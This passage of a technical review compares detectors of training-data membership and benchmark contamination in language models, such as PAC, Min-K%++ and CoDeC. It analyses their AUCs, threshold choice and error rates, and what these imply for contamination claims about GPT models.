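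Both detectors got worse on very large files. On StarCoder2, the loss attack's AUC fell from 0.689 on small files to 0.520 on the largest, while PAC's fell from 0.710 to 0.625. PAC did best, with an AUC of 0.718, on files rich in letters and digits, which tend to have many comments and descriptive names. This may be because models memorise distinctive wording more readily than program logic, or because seen and unseen files differ more in their comments.

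Koohestani's variant, PAC-AST, is meant to improve the copies by preserving the program's syntax. It converts the program into a syntax tree, in which each node is a construct such as a declaration or a number, and swaps only nodes of the same kind. For example, if a Java program sets a width to 40 and a height to 25, PAC-AST might exchange the two numbers, which leaves the program valid. Koohestani and colleagues later tested the idea, under the name AST-PAC, on code models of up to 7 billion parameters.

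The thesis found that PAC-AST improves as files become more complex:

| Java files | StarCoder2: PAC / PAC-AST | Mellum: PAC / PAC-AST | SmolLM3: PAC / PAC-AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.652 / 0.558 | 0.699 / 0.579 | 0.603 / 0.531 |
| Moderate | 0.684 / 0.612 | 0.711 / 0.628 | 0.597 / 0.568 |
| Complex | 0.643 / 0.639 | 0.670 / 0.660 | 0.516 / 0.559 |

On the two code models, PAC-AST only matches ordinary PAC. It is clearly better in one case, complex files on SmolLM3. Koohestani points out that complex files offer more nodes to swap, so the typical share of changed text rises from about 5% in simple files to 17% in complex ones. The improvement may therefore have little to do with valid syntax. Testing this would require comparing PAC-AST's copies with ordinary PAC's at equal amounts of change.

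### Program code: behind it in a competition

Six months after the thesis, PAC did worse than the loss attack on one of the same models. The occasion was the Poisoned Chalice competition, held in July 2026 alongside a software engineering conference in Montreal. Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report*, give these AUCs for StarCoder2-3B:

| Detector | AUC |
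|---|---|
| SERSEM | 0.773 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.597 |
| Loss attack | 0.594 |
| CalibratedProbs | 0.591 |
| PAC | 0.563 |

*SERSEM* (Dikici, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, which needs access to the model's weights. It counts predictable syntax less and comments, long names and other traces of a human author more, and combines this with a probe of the model's internal activity. It also reached 0.753 on Mellum, which the competitors had not been able to practise on, while the other detectors scored between 0.568 and 0.613. CalibratedProbs, the only other entry, adjusts the average log-probability for how varied a file's tokens are.

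PAC's last place is uncertain. Because PAC is slow, the organisers ran it on 1,000 files and the other methods on 5,000. With half of the 1,000 files being members, the standard error of PAC's AUC would be about 0.018. The gap of 0.031 to the loss attack is then only about one and a half standard errors. Even so, PAC does not have the lead here that it had in the thesis.

The organisers had tried to remove the distribution shift. According to the website of their competition, Poisoned Chalice, they trained a word-count classifier on 500,000 files to tell the two groups apart, and kept only the files it got wrong. This removed easy cases, such as files that mention a date or a software library too recent for the training data.

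However, this filter may have reversed the shift instead of removing it. If a date of 2024 marks a file as a non-member, the filter discards non-members with that date and keeps members that look new and non-members that look old. Katzy and colleagues say that keywords alone could not distinguish the remaining groups. But if they used a single classifier, it misclassified every remaining file, so reversing its answers would classify them all correctly. A detector that gives higher scores to familiar-looking text would do worse on these files, even if it also detected real memorisation. PAC's 0.563 could therefore be too low, and its 0.662 in the thesis could be too high.

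A method that learns from labelled files can instead learn the reversed pattern. Probing a model's internal activity usually involves training a small classifier, and the competitors had labelled files that had passed through the same filter. Some of SERSEM's large lead may come from this, or from differences between the sources, since the members came from The Stack Edu, a selection of educational code, and the non-members from The Heap.

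The filter may not be the only reason PAC's performance fell. The thesis used only Java, while the competition also used Go, Python, Ruby and Rust. The thesis also took its members from The Heap and included near-duplicates among them. A difference in software is a less likely cause, since Koohestani helped write the competition's versions of PAC and the other baselines. Isolating the filter's effect would require running both detectors on the same files before and after filtering.

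### Newer detectors

Min-K%++ and PAC both date from 2024, and researchers usually compare newer detectors with Min-K%++. In *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that makes the model's probabilities sharper or flatter and measures how the text's score changes. They report that Min-K% Prob and Min-K%++ often come close to random guessing when members and non-members share a distribution, which agrees with the results from Meeus and colleagues. They also report that their own method does better on MIMIR, but they did not test PAC on it.

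PAC is also missing from *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, published in September 2026, even though that paper uses StackMIAsub. The paper introduces Energy Transfer Detection, which subtracts half of the model's uncertainty at each position from the loss there and counts each distinct token only once. Across five models, it averaged 0.696 on WikiMIA and 0.628 on StackMIAsub, higher than all seven methods it was compared with. Min-K%++ averaged 0.677 and 0.587, so it was no better on the Stack Exchange posts than the older Min-K% Prob, which averaged 0.593.

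That 0.628 can't be compared directly with PAC's 0.621 because the two averages cover different models. The two set-ups also give different results for the same model. For GPT-Neo-2.7B on StackMIAsub, Min-K% Prob scored 0.577 in the newer paper and 0.590 in Ye and colleagues' experiments, a larger difference than the one between the two averages. There is no basis for ranking the detectors until someone runs both on the same texts and models. Even then, a higher AUC on these posts would be weak evidence that one detector is better, because counting words already scores 0.612.

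## From a score to a claim about a benchmark

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks pairs of texts, and computing it doesn't require a threshold. But a claim such as "this model's training data included most of the GSM8K test questions" requires a threshold for which scores count as evidence of membership. The claim also depends on how often the detector is wrong at that threshold.

### Choosing the threshold

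Ye and colleagues set the threshold using labelled examples. They drew random subsets containing 10% to 50% of each test set, and on each subset they picked the threshold that gave the highest F1. This measure combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are members) with recall (another name for the true positive rate):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

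With thresholds chosen this way, PAC correctly classified 65% of the WikiMIA passages and 58% of the StackMIAsub posts. Guessing would get about 50%, since both sets are close to half members. The best of the four older detectors in this test got 59% and 55%.

PAC's threshold varied little across subsets, and Ye and colleagues conclude that a small labelled sample is enough to set it. That conclusion is reasonable for more text of the same kind, but the result doesn't show that a threshold found on Wikipedia passages will work on maths problems. They also tested a mixture of the two collections, where accuracy was again 58%. If they simply merged the two, 83% of the mixture was Stack Exchange posts, so this result is weak evidence about whether a threshold set on one kind of text works on another. A benchmark that may have leaked into a closed model also has no labels with which to set a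 threshold.

Maximising F1 also favours a lenient threshold when the detector is weak. Take 100 members and 100 non-members, with invented results for three thresholds:

| Threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 65 | 35 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lenient | 95 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| So low that it flags everything | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The strict and lenient thresholds are equally accurate, but the lenient one has a much higher F1. Even flagging everything gives a higher F1 than the strict threshold. A tester who picks thresholds by F1 should therefore expect many flags, whether or not the benchmark leaked.

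### Getting probabilities out of a closed model

To run PAC on a commercial model, Ye and colleagues had to recover log-probabilities that the interface did not show, by raising a token's bias until it drew level with a listed token. The subtraction they then make follows from how a language model produces probabilities. It first gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. If token u has logit ℓ(u), its log-probability is

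$$\log p(u) = \ell(u) - \log\sum_{j} e^{\ell(j)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the second term is the same for every token at that position. Two tokens' log-probabilities therefore differ by as much as their logits do. If a bias of γ makes u's logit equal to that of a listed token τ, then ℓ(u) + γ = ℓ(τ), so log p(u) = log p(τ) − γ.

With ten queries per token, a tester can estimate γ to within about 0.1 if the bias can be anything from 0 to 100. Fifteen queries narrow that to about 0.003, but increase the number of calls needed to test a 100-token text and its copies from about 6,000 to 9,000. Fifty questions of that length would then take 450,000 calls, which may be why Ye and colleagues tested only 50 GSM8K questions on GPT-4.

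OpenAI still offers the two features this method needs, but not on all its models. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, lists a bias of −100 to 100 on any token and log-probabilities for up to 20 candidates at each position. It also notes that support differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities. The entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, doesn't mention them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports getting log-probabilities from both models with the reasoning effort set to "none", but GPT-6 Astra does not support that setting.

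The interface also returns log-probabilities only for tokens in the model's reply, not for the text a user sends, so a tester has to cut the benchmark question off at each point and get the model to continue it. A base model does this naturally, but a chat model given half a maths question may start answering it instead. A low probability for the next word therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the question is unfamiliar.

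PAC still works on any model with public weights. But researchers can no longer repeat the full GPT case study through OpenAI, which set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 versions listed in its *Deprecation notice*.

### The GPT case study

Ye and colleagues applied PAC to four OpenAI models and three datasets. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, AQuA contains algebra problems, and TOXIGEN is a machine-generated collection for research on hate speech. This table gives the share of items that PAC flagged as members and the number it tested:

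| Dataset | davinci-002 | babbage-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.3% of 1,319 | 84.6% of 1,319 | 82.0% of 200 | 64.0% of 50 |
| AQuA | 89.8% of 254 | 72.4% of 254 | 13.5% of 200 | 34.0% of 50 |
| TOXIGEN | 45.5% of 178 | 33.7% of 178 | 5.1% of 178 | 6.7% of 178 |
| All items | 89.4% | 77.7% | 34.6% | 21.9% |

They treat these shares as contamination rates and conclude that contamination is widespread. The paper's text reports contamination of "up to 91.4% on davinci-002", which matches no figure in the table.

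The last row is also misleading as a comparison between models. It pools all the items, and TOXIGEN makes up 64% of GPT-4's items but only 31% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. If each dataset counts equally, GPT-4 averages 34.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 33.5%, so the apparent improvement disappears.

A bigger problem is that the study has no control set of similar items that the models cannot have seen. Ye and colleagues don't report how many newly written maths problems PAC would flag, or which threshold they used. Without this information, readers can't convert the share of flagged items into a contamination rate.

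### What a flagged share implies

Suppose a share c of a benchmark's items were in the training data. The detector flags a share t of those (its true positive rate) and a share f of the rest (its false positive rate). The flagged share F is then

$$F = c\,t + (1-c)\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{F-f}{t-f}$$

F must lie between f and t. On balanced data, accuracy is the average of t and 1 − f, so t − f = 2 × accuracy − 1. PAC's accuracy of 0.65 on WikiMIA therefore implies a gap of 0.30 between the two rates, and its accuracy of 0.58 on StackMIAsub implies a gap of only 0.16.

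The gap alone doesn't fix the rates, and the answer depends heavily on them. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, where F is 0.64, two equally accurate detectors would give very different results:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | Implied contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.70 | (0.64 − 0.40) / 0.30 = 80% |
| 0.55 | 0.85 | (0.64 − 0.55) / 0.30 = 30% |

The small sample adds more uncertainty. With 50 questions, the standard error of the flagged share is about 7 percentage points. Dividing by 0.30 gives a standard error of about 23 points for the contamination estimate, even if the tester knows both rates exactly.

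PAC flagged 95.3% of the maths problems for davinci-002, so its true positive rate must be at least 0.953. If the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 0.30, the false positive rate must be at least 0.653, and PAC would flag about two in three problems that the model had never seen. Estimated contamination would still be at least 84%, because the true positive rate can't exceed 1.

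But those rates cannot also hold for TOXIGEN, where PAC flagged only 45.5% of items on the same model. A detector that flags at least 65% of unseen items would flag more than 45.5% overall, even if none of the items had leaked. So if Ye and colleagues used one threshold for both datasets, the error rates must depend on the kind of text, and the WikiMIA figures must be wrong for at least one of the two datasets.

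This could have happened in two ways. Maths problems may get higher PAC scores than short statements, whether or not the model has seen them, because scrambling a chain of quantities does more damage. In that case, much of the 95.3% could be false alarms. Alternatively, GSM8K may have appeared in the training data many times, which would make its items much easier to detect than passages the model saw once. The 95.3% could then be close to the truth. Ye and colleagues did find that PAC's AUC rose as they trained a model on the same texts more often.

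A control would help a lot to settle this. Someone could write a few hundred new problems in the style of GSM8K and run PAC on them with the same threshold. The share flagged would estimate f, and since t is at most 1, the contaminated share of GSM8K must be at least (F − f) / (1 − f). If PAC flagged 40% of the new problems, at least 92% of GSM8K would have been in davinci-002's training data. If it flagged 95%, the lower limit would be only 6%.

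### Shuffled answer options as a control

Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question provides a control without new questions, because the order usually doesn't affect what the question means. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. Its method is separate from PAC, although both compare a text with reordered versions of itself.

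A question with four options has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The method computes the log-probability of the question with its options in each order, and flags the question if the published order scores highest. If every order is equally likely to score highest, the method flags 1 in 24 questions by chance, or about 4%. The number of orders therefore sets the expected false positive rate, and users don't need to choose a threshold.

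To test PAC, Ni and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large English benchmark of exam questions, and trained LLaMA2-7B further on 500 of them. They did the same with CMMLU, its Chinese counterpart, and Qwen2-7B. Because they picked the 500 at random, the training questions (members) and the other 500 (non-members) do not differ systematically in topic or date. Accuracy on MMLU was 0.710 after one pass through the 500 training questions and 0.909 after ten.

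The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall. After one pass on MMLU, recall was 0.62, so the method flagged 310 of the 500 members. Precision was 0.76, so it flagged 310 / 0.76 ≈ 408 questions in all. The other 98 were non-members, which is 20% of 500. The same calculation gives the rest of this table:

| Training passes | MMLU, LLaMA2-7B: true / false positive rate | CMMLU, Qwen2-7B: true / false positive rate |
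|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.93 / 0.18 | 0.82 / 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.97 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.05 |

On CMMLU the false positive rate is close to the expected 4%, but on MMLU it is about five times as high. One likely reason is that people order options by habit, listing numbers from smallest to largest and putting "none of the above" last. A model that has learned these habits will assign a higher probability to the published order even if the question was not in its training data. Another possibility is that LLaMA2's original training data included some of the supposed non-members, since MMLU was public before Meta trained the model.

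The CMMLU result fits either explanation. Ni and colleagues suspect that CMMLU's makers or the model developers shuffled its options, which would remove both the natural order and any match with a memorised order. The extra training is a less likely cause of the false alarms on MMLU, because their rate fell slightly as training continued.

Ni and colleagues offer a second version for options that may have been shuffled. It looks for any one order whose probability stands out from those of the other 23. This version is much weaker. At the threshold they recommend, its accuracy on MMLU was 0.514 after one pass, barely better than guessing, and 0.803 after ten.

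They also ran the first version on 35 open models. On CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, it flagged 42% of the questions for Qwen2-72B, and the Qwen models' shares were almost ten times those of other models. This is stronger evidence of contamination than a high share for one model. A natural order of options should affect every model that handles Chinese well, so it would not easily explain why one family stands out. However, a better model may also have learned these ordering habits better.

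The method can't check GSM8K, whose questions have no answer options to shuffle. Its accuracy is also hard to compare with PAC's, because Ni and colleagues put the 500 questions at the very end of training, so a model's memory of them should be strongest.

### Judging a whole dataset at once

A test for benchmark leakage can combine evidence from all the questions without deciding whether each one leaked. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that detecting whether a single example was in a large language model's training data is close to impossible, but combining weak signals over a whole dataset is much easier.

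The gap of 0.16 between PAC's error rates on StackMIAsub is of little use for judging one post, but it could be enough to judge a whole benchmark. If the same gap held for a fully leaked benchmark, and a tester ran PAC on 500 of its questions and 500 comparable unseen ones, the flagged shares would differ by 16 points, with a standard error of about 3 points. That is far more than chance would produce. The example is optimistic, since part of the 0.16 probably comes from the date gap in StackMIAsub, and finding comparable unseen questions is still the hard part.

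Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a method called CoDeC that takes its comparison from the benchmark itself. It measures the average log-probability of an item's tokens, first alone and then with another item from the same dataset placed in front of it. If the dataset is new to the model, the extra item usually helps, because it shows the model the format, vocabulary and typical content. If the model has memorised the dataset, the extra item adds little and may disturb its recall. The CoDeC score is the share of items for which the extra text makes the prediction worse:

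$$S_{\text{CoDeC}} = \frac{\text{number of items with a lower log-probability in context}}{\text{number of items}}$$

If 85 of 100 items become harder to predict, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues tested this score on 13 models with known training data and reported an AUC of 99.9%, against 89.6% for zlib and 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. This AUC is the chance that a dataset in the training data scores higher than one outside it, so it isn't comparable with AUCs for single texts. They did not test PAC.

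The seen and unseen datasets also differed in ways other than membership. The unseen ones were newer than the models' training data and included recent benchmarks and news, while the seen ones included large collections such as parts of the Pile. A second experiment is more convincing on this point. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, including ones new to the model, and the score rose above 90% each time.

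CoDeC's definition of contamination covers training on test items and also training on related, reworded or synthetic data that teaches the model a dataset's patterns. For example, after Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on some MMLU questions, CoDeC also gave high scores to MMLU questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. They say that a high score does not prove that the dataset itself was in the training data. A developer who trained only on a benchmark's official practice questions might well get a high score too.

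This makes CoDeC more useful for checking whether a benchmark score reflects general skill than whether the test leaked. Zawalski and colleagues treat a CoDeC score above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%, so the researchers advise comparing several models on the same dataset.

Developers can also check the training data. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used CoDeC and searched its post-training data, the data for the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The search covered both copies and paraphrases. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data, that matched questions in 22 of 30 benchmarks.

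For commercial models whose probabilities are unavailable, *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) describes an audit based on generated text alone. It sets a separate baseline for each model using datasets from after 2025. This provides the control that the GPT case study lacked, but newer datasets may also differ from the benchmark in topic and style, a weakness shared with WikiMIA. The paper presents its results for commercial models as exploratory rather than definite findings of contamination.

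Later training can weaken the signals that all these methods rely on, though the effect varies. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that detectors' AUCs fell after further training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that 89% of the signal survived post-training in OLMo 2, an open model.

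Word-for-word reproduction is more direct evidence. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models produced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input. A long exact match is unlikely to happen by chance, so this evidence depends much less on a threshold or a control group. But it finds only items that a model has memorised well enough to reproduce, so it can miss a benchmark that was in the training data.
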